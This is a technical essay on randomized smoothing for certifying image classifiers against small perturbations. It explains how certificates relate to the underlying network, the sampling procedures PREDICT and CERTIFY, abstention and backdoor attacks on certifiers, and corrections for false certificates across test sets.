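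Anyone who sends a photograph straight to h therefore has no guarantee. They might do this because the wrapper is too slow, or because a second product uses the same weights. Suppose a hummingbird photograph has a true certificate of radius 1.145, and an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.3 that makes h return "gibbon". The certificate is still true, because g returns "hummingbird" for the altered photograph, but it doesn't cover h's output.

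If D ignored its input and always returned the same picture of an elephant, f and g would assign every input the same class, and every photograph would receive the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. These certificates would all be true, but they would depend on h only through its classification of that one picture.

Without a denoiser, the base classifier f is the network itself, so the certificate is as closely tied to the network as smoothing allows. Even then, f and the smoothed classifier g can classify the same input differently.

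### A true certificate where the network disagrees

Proposition 6 of Cohen and colleagues is the general form of the earlier one-number example, in which R fell far short of the true radius. The same construction also separates f from g. Choose any radius τ, set σ = 1 and let

t = −Φ⁻¹(½Φ(τ)).

The base classifier f returns −1 from −t to t and +1 everywhere else. For τ = 0.5, Φ(τ) is 0.691, half of that is 0.346, and t = 0.397.

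At the input 0, a noisy copy lands outside the interval with probability 0.691, so +1 wins the vote and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.691) = 0.5. As in the earlier example, no more than 30.9% of the noisy copies of any other input land inside the interval. So g returns +1 for every number, and the certificate at 0 is true.

But f returns −1 at 0, and over 0.794 of the certified interval, which has length 1. Anyone who read the certificate as a statement about f would be wrong at the certified input and at most of the inputs around it.

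With photographs, f and g can disagree throughout the certified ball. The noise on the hummingbird's copies has a typical length of about 194, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. The network f could return "gibbon" for every picture within 190 of the hummingbird photograph, and practically no noisy copy would land in that region. If f returned "hummingbird" on 99% of the copies outside it, a typical run of CERTIFY would issue a radius close to 1.145. For every picture within that radius, g would return "hummingbird" while f returned "gibbon".

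In practice, training on one noise level can produce a milder version of this problem. Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise of σ = 1.0 and placed it before a CIFAR-10 classifier. Together they labelled 35.5% of pictures correctly at that noise level but only 13.9% at σ = 0.25, even though people can recognise the less noisy pictures much more easily. Accuracy under heavy noise therefore does not guarantee accuracy under light noise or without noise.

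Two-class linear classifiers are the favourable case because smoothing does not change their answers. Their decision boundary is flat, so unless an input lies exactly on it, more than half of the symmetric noise cloud around the input falls on the input's side, and g agrees with f for every σ. R is the exact distance to the boundary, so the certificate holds for both f and g, and a shift slightly longer than R in the right direction changes both answers. Flat boundaries are not enough with three classes. They can confine one class to a narrow wedge, and at an input inside the wedge the neighbouring classes can outvote it.

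### What the votes do establish about the network

A certificate depends on a lower bound p for p_A. If that bound is correct, f returns the leading class on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that f then also returns this class on more than half of the noisy copies of any input less than R from x.

For the hummingbird, with p = 0.98899 and σ = 0.5, f returns "hummingbird" on at least 98.9% of the noisy copies of the original photograph. If the photograph is shifted in any direction, the share is still at least 90% for a shift of length 0.5 and at least 61% for a shift of length 1. These bounds describe the network's behavior over large collections of noisy pictures, but they don't identify any single picture that f labels "hummingbird".

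If p_A is below 1, f must make errors on points close to many of the noisy copies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) derives this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

The oldest isoperimetric inequality is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area. Adding a thin strip of the same width around each shape therefore adds the least area to the circle. The Gaussian version uses a region's probability under a Gaussian distribution instead of its area. Among regions with the same probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least when widened.

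Let E be the set of all inputs for which f does not return the leading class. The argument then has three steps.

1. E contains a share 1 − p_A of the noisy copies. A half-space with that share begins at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
2. Widening the half-space by this distance brings its wall to x, the centre of the cloud, so the widened half-space contains exactly half of the copies.
3. E gains at least as much from the same widening. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of an input that f labels differently.

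If p_A were exactly 0.99 for the hummingbird, this distance would be 1.163. E already contains the 1% of copies that f labels as something else, so at least another 49% are labelled "hummingbird" but lie within 1.163 of a differently labelled picture. Widening E by 2.33 in total takes in at least 99% of all copies. The copies lie about 194 from the photograph, so nearly all of them are far closer to an error than to the photograph.

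### One number, two bounds

The distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is also the certified radius for g. No shorter shift of the photograph can change g's answer, so the radius is a lower bound on the distance from the photograph to the nearest input that g labels differently. It is also an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy of the photograph to the nearest input that f labels differently.

The same expression appears twice because the half-space is the extreme case in both arguments. Among all networks with a given p_A, a half-space loses votes fastest when the photograph shifts, which is the worst case for g. Its errors also lie as far as possible from the typical noisy copy, which is the best case for f. Both bounds grow with p_A, so increasing one doesn't reduce the other.

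Sampling makes the two distances differ slightly. CERTIFY computes its radius from a lower confidence bound on p_A. The true p_A may be higher, so that radius is not a valid upper limit for f, which requires an upper confidence bound instead. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and α = 0.001 for each bound, the certified radius for g is 1.145 and the upper limit for f is about 1.18.

Ford and colleagues tested five networks by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, searching for the nearest error to each copy with a 200-step attack, and taking the median distance. The medians were close to the largest distance the inequality allows for each network's error rate. This suggests that rearranging a network's errors under noise would gain little, and that the network must make fewer errors for them to lie further from typical noisy copies.

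### How far the photograph itself is from an error

The isoperimetric bound applies to typical noisy copies, but not to the clean photograph. The photograph sits at the centre of the cloud, where almost none of the copies lie, so the votes barely constrain f's own robust distance at that input.

The distance can be zero, as in the one-number example, where f gives the other answer at x itself. At the other extreme, f could return "hummingbird" for every picture within 194.8 of the photograph and something else for every picture farther away. About 99% of the noisy copies would fall within that distance, so p_A would again be 0.99. In general, the largest possible distance is roughly σ√d, where d is the number of input values, because nearly all noise vectors have about that length and f must err on some of them. For σ = 0.5, this is half the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white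 one.

In that second case, smoothing makes the classifier less robust. The prediction of f stays the same under any shift up to 194.8, but shifting the photograph by about 18 puts half of the noisy copies more than 194.8 from the original, so g can lose its majority.

Real networks fall between these extremes, often near the linear case. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest the clean picture. Most of the distances were close to what a flat boundary would give. The network that differed most from this had been trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than a flat boundary would give. For many pictures, then, a smoothing radius may be a fair estimate of f's own robust distance.

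It fails as a guarantee, and one of their examples shows by how much. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network returned "miniature poodle" on 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. If "miniature poodle" had been the only wrong label among the noisy copies, the ideal certificate for g would have had a radius about ten times the distance at which f's label changed.

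Drawing more noisy copies would not close this gap, because the vote contains too little information about f near the photograph. A guarantee for f there requires analyzing the network's own scores, as *LipNeXt* does for its deterministic certificates.

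## The sampled predictor that answers in use

A smoothing certificate describes g, but the program people query, the sampled predictor, can only estimate g's answer. It draws new noisy copies of the input for every query, so it can return different results for the same photograph.

### How PREDICT chooses an answer

Cohen and colleagues call their sampled predictor PREDICT. It doesn't compute a radius, so it needs far fewer copies than CERTIFY. For an input x, it works as follows.

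1. Draw n noisy copies of x and run f on each.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as these votes, in either direction.
4. If that probability is α or less, return the leading class. Otherwise, abstain.

The test in step 3 comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016), which illustrates it with an opinion poll. Of 890 Iowa Republicans, about 276 chose Donald Trump and 214 chose Ted Cruz. If the two were tied, their 490 combined votes would split at least this unevenly with probability 0.006. A pollster using the usual 5% level would conclude that Trump led, but PREDICT with α = 0.001 would abstain.

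The test counts uneven splits in both directions because PREDICT picks the leading class after seeing the votes, and either class could have led by luck. PREDICT needs this stricter test because it uses the same copies to choose the class and to test its lead, whereas CERTIFY chooses the class from a separate pilot batch. Hung and Fithian prove that the test needs no further correction for the number of classes, even when there are 1,000 and any of them could have led by luck. Their proof bounds the error rate among the cases in which the wrong class leads, whichever class that is.

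*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that the original method doesn't handle ties properly. A tie for first place is harmless in PREDICT, because the probability in step 3 is then 1 and the program abstains.

Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). For most photographs, the true error rate is far below α, because PREDICT errs only if a wrong class leads and its lead passes the test. The proof uses only the bound of α on the probability that such a lead passes. It leaves out the probability that a wrong class leads at all, which is practically zero for a photograph like the hummingbird, where 99% of the noisy copies agree.

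Proposition 1 concerns agreement with g, and g may be wrong about the photograph. Cohen and colleagues therefore call an answer accurate if it matches g and correct if it matches the true label. They ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, using the top class among 100,000 copies as a stand-in for g's answer.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
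| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Inaccurate answers rounded to 0% of the results at every sample size. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, with 4 points becoming correct answers and 7 becoming incorrect ones. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were thus on photographs that g gets wrong anyway. The larger sample also raised the time per prediction from 0.15 seconds to 15 seconds.

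### Forcing an abstention

These abstention rates are for ordinary photographs. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can raise them a great deal. The certificate guarantees only that the leading class keeps more votes than any other inside the certified radius, and its lead may be tiny near the edge.

In the hummingbird example, σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p_A is 0.98899 and the certified radius is 1.145. If f is the worst case from the proof of Theorem 1, a half-space whose boundary is exactly that far from the input, a shift of 1.14 toward the boundary reduces the "hummingbird" share to about 50.4%. With 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the leading of two classes needs at least 553 votes to pass PREDICT's test. "Hummingbird" reaches 553 votes in about one query in a thousand, so PREDICT abstains on more than 99.8% of queries.

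The certificate is still true, since g returns "hummingbird" at the shifted photograph. PREDICT's guarantee holds too, because an abstention never counts as an error. But the user has no answer, and a system that sorts photographs or steers a car may need one. Together, the two guarantees establish only that an attacker within the radius can rarely get a wrong class out of the program on any one query. (Over many queries, rare errors add up.)

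### A radius with a margin

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy without working it out: certify a smaller radius, within which the leading class stays ahead by some margin. The formula follows from the proof of Theorem 1, where the leading class keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote after a shift of length ‖δ‖. To keep this share at q or more, apply Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearrange. The condition becomes ‖δ‖ ≤ R(q), where

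R(q) = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Setting q = ½ gives the ordinary radius, because Φ⁻¹(½) = 0. A higher q reduces the radius by σΦ⁻¹(q), the same amount for every photograph.

The required q depends on how reliably the program must answer. Suppose a user draws 1,000 copies per query at α = 0.001 and wants an answer at least 99.9% of the time. With two classes, the leading class needs 553 votes. If its true share were exactly 0.553, it would fall short in about half of all queries. The vote count has a standard deviation of about 15.5, and reaching 553 votes with 99.9% probability requires an average about 3.1 standard deviations higher. So q must be 0.601, and since Φ⁻¹(0.601) is about 0.255, this margin reduces the radius by 0.255σ.

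For the hummingbird, this reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 1.02. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, again with a 99.9% chance of an answer.

| Copies per query | Vote share needed | Radius lost | Hummingbird's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.83σ | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.255σ | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.08σ | 1.10 |

Using ten times as many copies reduces the loss to about a third of its size. With a hundred copies, the program needs little computation and can answer for most ordinary photographs, but the hummingbird's radius shrinks by more than a third if the program must also answer under attack.

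The test is hardest to pass when there are only two classes. When the remaining votes split among several rivals, the runner-up has fewer than 447 votes and the leading class passes more easily. The figures in the table are therefore safe to use for any number of classes.

The shortened certificate involves two separate probabilities. CERTIFY estimates p_A once, and the estimate is too high with probability at most α. If it isn't too high, every later query within 1.02 of the photograph has at least a 99.9% chance of returning "hummingbird".

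The formula also requires p_A to be a share of all the noisy copies. Some systems discard copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that using the share among the remaining copies can give a false radius. In its example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the system keeps only copies below −1, which it labels 0, or above 1, which it labels 1. At −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining copies, which gives a radius of 0.19 under the usual formula. But the answer changes at zero, 0.1 away. As shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, labels 0 and 1 get 18.4% and 13.6%, and Theorem 1 then gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

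PREDICT's test also leaves out votes for classes outside the top two. This is harmless because omitting them doesn't change which class is ahead, and PREDICT doesn't compute a radius.

### A certificate for the finite-sample predictor

The margin calculation starts from a certificate for g and then adds what PREDICT needs. One can also prove a bound for the finite-sample predictor directly. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that output numbers, such as a car's future path or a drone's control commands, instead of classes.

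The sampled predictor runs the model on N noisy copies of the input and groups the outputs into clusters. Within each cluster, it drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. It then picks one cluster's average at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked. It uses clusters because averaging all the outputs together can be dangerous. If half the outputs steer a drone to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, their average steers it into the obstacle.

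The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this N-copy predictor's output lands in a stated region after any input shift of length up to r. The argument is easiest with one cluster and a box-shaped region, which sets a permitted range for each output number. Suppose N = 30 and the predictor drops the six highest and six lowest values of each number. If at most six of the 30 outputs lie outside the box, any value too high or too low is among those dropped, so the average of the rest must be inside. Now suppose that 95% of noisy copies of the original input give outputs in the box. The same Gaussian bound as before shows that at least 90% still do after any shift of up to 0.36σ. The chance that at most six of 30 then fall outside is at least 97%.

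With several clusters, the bound also has to account for how many copies land in each cluster and how likely the predictor is to pick that cluster. As in the classification case, the shares at the original input are unknown, so Figueiredo and colleagues estimate them from a separate batch with Clopper–Pearson bounds. Their certificate therefore has one probability for the estimate and another for each answer.

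The theorem requires the division of the outputs into clusters to stay the same for every input in the ball, but the method builds that division from samples around the original input. If a program received an altered input and formed new clusters from samples around it, the theorem would not cover the resulting predictor.

In a simulated task with 30 copies per decision, the drone crashed on 10 of 100 flights with the clustered predictor, 36 with the original controller, and 41 with a single trimmed average. The certificate covers each control command separately, so it doesn't bound the number of crashes.

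### When the input has already been altered

In all these calculations, the certificate is for a clean input, which the attacker then alters. In use, nobody knows whether an attacker has already altered the picture the program receives.

In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) distinguish two uses of certificates. Offline certification measures robustness on test images before release. Online certification checks each input as it arrives, and they write that a certificate then guarantees that no attacker manipulated the input. Cullen and colleagues reject this reading, and they are right, because an altered image can have its own certificate. Research papers often describe the radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, which makes sense in an experiment where the researcher knows the true label and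 starts from a clean image. In use, the input may already be altered, and the nearest image with a different answer may be the clean original.

Altered images that receive certificates are not hard to find. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents images that certified classifiers mislabel with strong certificates, after changes that are large in norm but subtle to the eye. The certificates are valid because they only concern the neighbourhood of the altered image.

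Cullen and colleagues accept that a true certificate at the received picture means that any tampering shorter than its radius made no difference to g's answer. This is what a defence against small perturbations is supposed to achieve, so they go too far in arguing that the only reliable and actionable information a certification method currently gives is the absence of a certificate.

A missing certificate is also weak evidence of an attack. PREDICT abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each. CERTIFY has to prove more, and at any useful radius it fails to certify many clean photographs. Cullen and colleagues note that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certificates because they often lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

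The reply, however, requires a certificate for the picture received, which PREDICT doesn't supply. At Cohen and colleagues' settings, producing one takes 100,100 network runs per query, compared with 100 or 1,000 for PREDICT. A user who certifies only a test set beforehand and then runs PREDICT learns how often similar photographs are robust, but gets no radius for a new one.

The reply also concerns g's answer to the original, where the sampled predictor might have abstained. But the margin formula shows that if the attacker's change was shorter than 1.02, the sampled predictor, using 1,000 copies, would have had at least a 99.9% chance of answering "hummingbird" for the original.

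Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that the certified radius is 1.145 can skip every smaller change and start searching beyond it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this idea to find better adversarial examples, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That helps against outsiders, but anyone who has a copy of the network can run CERTIFY themselves.

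They also worry more broadly that a user who hears the word "guarantee" may decide that no other protection is necessary. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the way researchers present certificates makes false confidence likely. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users behave.

### The same objections to deterministic certificates

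Almost none of this criticism depends on sampling, and Cullen and colleagues direct it at deterministic methods as well. It applies, for example, to the two-number classifier that answers "yes" when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive. At (2, 1), the classifier answers "yes" with an exact ℓ2 radius of 1 and no failure probability. Suppose the original input was (1, 0), where the score is −2 and the answer is "no", and an attacker moved it to (2, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The certificate at (2, 1) is still true, but it doesn't reveal the attack. If the attacker had been limited to a distance below 1, the original answer would also have been "yes", by the same argument as for smoothing.

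A mismatch between the certified norm and the attacker's also affects both kinds of certificate. An ℓ2 radius of 1.145 doesn't cover a change of one brightness level in every value of the hummingbird photograph, whether the radius comes from votes or from a proof about the network.

The two kinds of certificate differ in whether an attacker can force an abstention. If a deterministic verifier has certified a clean photograph, the network itself returns the certified class everywhere in the ball. It doesn't take a vote over noisy samples, so an attacker within the radius can't make it abstain.

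This advantage shrinks if the system requires a new certificate for every input. An attacker who moves an input by s can reduce its true robust radius by up to s. A photograph with a radius of 1 may have only 0.6 left after a shift of 0.4, and a system that requires 0.7 would then abstain. With an incomplete verifier, the certified radius can fall by more than s, because the bounds may be looser at the new input. Some Lipschitz networks build abstention into the classifier, so that any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them.

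Lorenz and colleagues attacked deterministic certifiers by planting a backdoor during training, so that a trigger added to an input later makes certification fail. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable inputs by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier never issued a false certificate, but the inputs it could not certify passed to whatever fallback the system had, such as a human operator.

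## A test set of 500 images: combining certificates

Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, based on 500 images. They ran CERTIFY once on every hundredth image in the validation set, with σ = 0.25, 100,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001. CERTIFY returned the correct class with a radius of at least 0.5 for about 245 of the images.

Each run had at most a one in a thousand chance of issuing a false certificate. It takes further calculation to establish whether all 245 certificates are true together, or whether the share of truly certifiable pictures is close to 49%. As the test set grows, it becomes harder to guarantee that every certificate is true, but easier to guarantee that the true share is close to the measured one.

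A sound deterministic verifier needs neither calculation. None of its certificates can be false, so any collection of them is true, and the share it reports for a test set is exact.

### When every certificate has to be true

The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of 500 certificates has at most a 0.001 chance of being false (α = 0.001), the sum is at most 0.5, so all of them are true with probability at least 0.5. Cohen and colleagues also certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For those the sum is 10, so the bound gives no information, since a probability is never more than 1.

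The sum has to cover all 500 attempts, including those that ended without a certificate, because before the sampling every run had a chance of producing a false certificate and nobody could have known which 245 would succeed.

Drawing independent noise for each image improves the figures only slightly. The chance of at least one false certificate is then at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, for 500 images and 99.995% for 10,000. The expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 for 500 images and 10 for 10,000.

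The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which runs CERTIFY with α/m instead of α, where m is the number of images. The m chances of error then add up to at most α. For m = 500, each run has an error limit of two in a million. The largest radius that a unanimous vote of 100,000 can certify falls from about 3.81σ to 3.65σ. The radius for the hummingbird, with 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, falls from 1.145 to 1.136. Keeping the maximum at 3.81σ would take 190,000 copies per image.

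In picture segmentation, a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, so a picture needs one certificate per pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers two direct ways to certify a picture. Treating the complete labelling as one class is valid but rarely works, because changing one pixel's label produces a different class and no labelling gets a majority. Certifying each pixel separately works better, but the picture's radius is then the smallest radius of any pixel, and one abstention leaves the whole picture uncertified.

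Dividing α by the number of pixels adds less computation by itself than they suggest when they call it prohibitive. At α = 0.001, going from one pixel to a million only triples the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. Pixels with a close vote, such as those along the edge between a car and the road, need the most samples, and even a very large sample may not produce a certificate for them.

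Fischer and colleagues therefore let the program abstain on individual pixels. They fix a vote share τ of at least one half and test whether each pixel's leading class exceeds it. All pixels that pass get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), and the program abstains on the rest. With a correction for the number of tests, their method certified correct labels for up to 88% of the pixels in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

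*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) recommends the Holm correction as strictly better than Bonferroni's. It applies to yes-or-no tests, such as whether each of 500 images is robust at radius 0.5. The method ranks the images by the strength of their evidence, then tests the strongest against α/500, the next against α/499, and so on until one fails. An image that has passed and is truly robust can't produce a false certificate, so α only has to be shared among the images that remain. If 245 images pass, the last of them is tested against α/256. Compared with α/500, this adds only about 0.01σ to the largest radius for a unanimous vote.

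### How many of the 245 are true

One false certificate among 245 has little effect on a test accuracy, so it is enough to guarantee that few are false. This is much easier than guaranteeing that none are.

Of the m test images, m_good are good, meaning that g classifies them correctly everywhere within radius r, and the other m_bad are bad. Certified accuracy is m_good/m. Approximate certified accuracy is Y/m, where Y is the number of images that CERTIFY reports as correct and certified at r. This approximation can be too low because CERTIFY can miss good images, or too high because it can certify bad ones.

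Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues bounds the second error. Each bad picture enters Y with probability at most α, so the expected number of bad pictures in Y is at most α·m_bad. The actual number can be higher by luck. If the runs are independent, Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities can exceed its average, shows that with probability at least 1 − ρ the number is no more than

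α·m_bad + √(2·m_bad·α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

Here ρ is a second failure probability, for the statement about the whole test set. The good pictures in Y number at least Y minus this amount, and m_good can't be smaller than that. Replacing m_bad by m − m_good in the first term and by m under the root, then solving for m_good, gives

m_good/m ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

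For the ImageNet result, Y/m = 0.49, m = 500 and α = 0.001. With ρ = 0.001 as well, ln(1/ρ) is 6.91, and the three subtracted terms are 0.0010, 0.0053 and 0.0046. For 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and the allowance for exceeding that number by chance is 4.9. At least 240 of the images are therefore truly certifiable, which gives a certified accuracy of at least 48.0%.

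Even this is pessimistic. The number of false certificates among 500 independent runs follows at worst a binomial distribution, so the probability of five or more is below 0.0002. One can therefore be more than 99.9% sure that at most four are false, which gives 48.2%.

Cohen and colleagues applied the theorem to their 500 images with these values of α and ρ. When they plotted the corrected and uncorrected accuracies against the radius, the two lines almost coincided, and they report the uncorrected figures everywhere else.

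The table shows how the guarantees change with the size of the test set. The second column uses α = 0.001 for each run. The third gives the largest radius from 100,000 copies when the probability that all certificates are true must be 99.9%. The last gives the certified accuracy that Theorem 6 guarantees when the reported figure is 49%.

| Pictures | Limit on the chance of any false certificate | Largest radius with α/m | Guaranteed accuracy |
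|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 3.65σ | 48.0% |
| 10,000 | none | 3.60σ | 48.8% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 3.53σ | 48.9% |

A million runs could produce a thousand false certificates, yet the certified accuracy would be known to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

### The pictures are a sample too

Theorem 6 concerns the certified accuracy on these 500 photographs, but most readers care about accuracy on photographs in general, and another 500 would have given a different figure. If the 500 are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96·√(0.49 × 0.51/500), or about ±4.4 percentage points, which is several times the one point lost to possible false certificates.

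A deterministic verifier's results have the same margin of error. If it certified 245 of the same 500 images, the 49% would be exact for those images but uncertain by 4.4 points as an estimate for others. Voráček also certified 500 images when he compared confidence bounds on CIFAR-10, and he calls this number standard practice. Certifying all 10,000 test images would reduce the margin to about one point.

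For a statement about photographs in general, false certificates matter even less than Theorem 6 suggests. Let q be the chance that CERTIFY correctly labels and certifies a random photograph, and let θ be the true certified accuracy over all photographs. Then q is at most θ + (1 − θ)α, so θ is at least (q − α)/(1 − α). With 245 successes in 500, we can be 99.9% confident that q is at least about 42%. Allowing for false certificates lowers this bound by less than 0.1 percentage points. The confidence bound on q already covers the randomness in both the noise and the choice of photographs, so the noise needs no separate allowance.

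### Shared noise

A program might draw 100,000 noise patterns once and add the same ones to all 500 photographs, which can happen by accident if it resets its random number generator before each photograph. Each run is still valid, because for any one photograph the patterns are as random as newly drawn ones.

The union bound still holds, since adding up probabilities doesn't require independence. Fischer and colleagues rely on this to use the same noisy copies of a picture for all its pixels. One run of their network labels every pixel in a copy, so sharing the copies saves a great deal of computation.

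Theorem 6 no longer holds when the runs share noise, because Bernstein's inequality needs independent runs. In the extreme case, one unlucky set of noise patterns, with a chance of one in a thousand, could produce a false certificate for every bad picture at once. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but that alone shows only that the chance of five or more is at most 10%, compared with less than 0.02% when the noise is independent.

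Runs on similar photographs are independent if each run has its own noise, because the photographs are fixed and only the noise is random. This is true even if the test set contains the same hummingbird twice.

### Choosing the noise level afterwards

Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at three noise levels and reported the best classifier's result at each radius. At radius 0.5, approximate certified accuracy was 49% with σ = 0.25, 46% with σ = 0.5 and 38% with σ = 1.0.

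Picking the highest of three figures makes it more likely that the chosen figure is high by chance. For the 500 test images, applying Theorem 6 with ρ/3 for each classifier corrects for this. All three statements then hold together with probability 1 − ρ, and the guaranteed accuracy for σ = 0.25 drops from 48.0% to 47.8%. The correction is harder for new images, because the best classifier's lead may be partly due to these particular 500. A lead of three points may be too small to confirm with so few images. Choosing σ on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another avoids the bias.

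A list of the best results also mixes different classifiers. The 49% at radius 0.5 comes from the classifier with σ = 0.25, and the 37% at radius 1.0 comes from the one with σ = 0.5. No single classifier in the list has both figures. With σ = 0.25, no image can get a certified radius above 0.95 from 100,000 noisy copies, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0.

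Someone could make the same mistake with a single picture by certifying the hummingbird at all three noise levels and keeping the largest radius. This triples the chance of error, and the certificate covers the deployed program only if the program uses the noise level that gave that radius.

### Reading a whole curve

Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. Theorem 6 holds separately at each radius, with probability 1 − ρ. If a reader picks the most impressive of a hundred radii, the union bound limits the probability of error only to 100ρ, which is 10% for ρ = 0.001.

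Summing the probabilities is far too cautious here. CERTIFY computes one lower bound on p_A for each image and derives the radius from it. If that bound is correct, the certificate holds at its full radius and at every smaller one. A certificate can be false at some radius only if its bound is too high, and the number of such bounds doesn't depend on the radius. By the same use of Bernstein's inequality, at most five of the 500 bounds are too high, with probability at least 99.9%. Lowering the entire curve by five images, or one percentage point, therefore makes it hold at all radii simultaneously with that probability.

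### Rerunning until a certificate appears

When f's predictions under noise are split evenly between two classes, any certificate is false, and CERTIFY abstains with probability at least 0.999. But someone who wants a certificate can keep rerunning it with fresh noise. If each run has the maximum 0.001 probability of issuing a false certificate, the chance of getting at least one is 9.5% after 100 runs and 63% after 1,000. At 110 seconds per run, 1,000 runs take about 31 hours on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used.

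Rerunning CERTIFY until it succeeds produces a certificate that looks like any other, but its α of 0.001 is correct only for a single run.

A user can retry after an abstention if the total error probability across all attempts is at most α. Allowing the k-th attempt an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), which gives α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, keeps the total within α for any number of attempts.

### False certificates per certificate issued

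The limit α applies to attempts. The share of false certificates among those issued can be much larger if few inputs deserve one.

Suppose a company tests a million inputs at one fixed radius, the smoothed classifier is truly robust at only 10,000 of them, and CERTIFY certifies all 10,000. It may also falsely certify up to one in a thousand of the other 990,000, which is 990. At that maximum, 9% of the company's 10,990 certificates are false. If only 1,000 inputs were robust, about half of all certificates could be false. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate medical test can be wrong when the disease is rare.

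On the 500 ImageNet images, the effect is small. At radius 0.5, roughly half of the images receive a certificate, and the expected number of false certificates is about 0.26 out of 245, or 0.1%. At radius 3.0, where certified accuracy is 12%, the expected number is about 0.44 out of 60, or 0.7%.

The worst case also requires an unlikely arrangement of inputs. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A above Φ(2), or 97.725%, so an input that isn't robust at this radius must have p_A at or below that threshold. CERTIFY needs about 97,870 votes out of 100,000 to certify the input at this radius. If p_A is exactly at the threshold, it gets that many about once in a thousand runs. At 97.6% this happens roughly once in a hundred million runs, and at 97% practically never.

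So 990 false certificates would require all 990,000 non-robust inputs to have top-class probabilities almost exactly at the threshold. If those probabilities were spread evenly from zero up to the threshold, the expected number of false certificates would be about 0.1. Even if ten times as many were close to the threshold, the expected number would be about one.

This is a good reason to expect few false certificates in ordinary use, but unlike the limit of 990, it depends on an assumption about the inputs. It is also a weaker reason when an opponent selects the inputs, since he can look for ones near the threshold. A smaller α protects against both cases and has little downside. With α set to one in a million, the same company could expect at most one false certificate among its 10,000.

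### Using the failure probability more efficiently

A valid certification procedure may fail with probability up to α, but CERTIFY's failure probability is often lower. Voráček shows that part of this gap comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound. With n copies, there are only n + 1 possible vote counts and therefore only n + 1 possible bounds, so the error probability can't be exactly α for every value of p_A. The gap is greatest near unanimity, because the bound is never wrong when p_A is above α^(1/n).

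Voráček's remedy uses a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ordinary bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting at least the observed count reaches α. The randomized bound is the value of p at which the chance of a higher count, plus W times the chance of exactly the observed count, reaches α. It lies between the ordinary bounds for this count and the next one up. Its error probability is exactly α for every p_A, and he proves that no valid bound does better.

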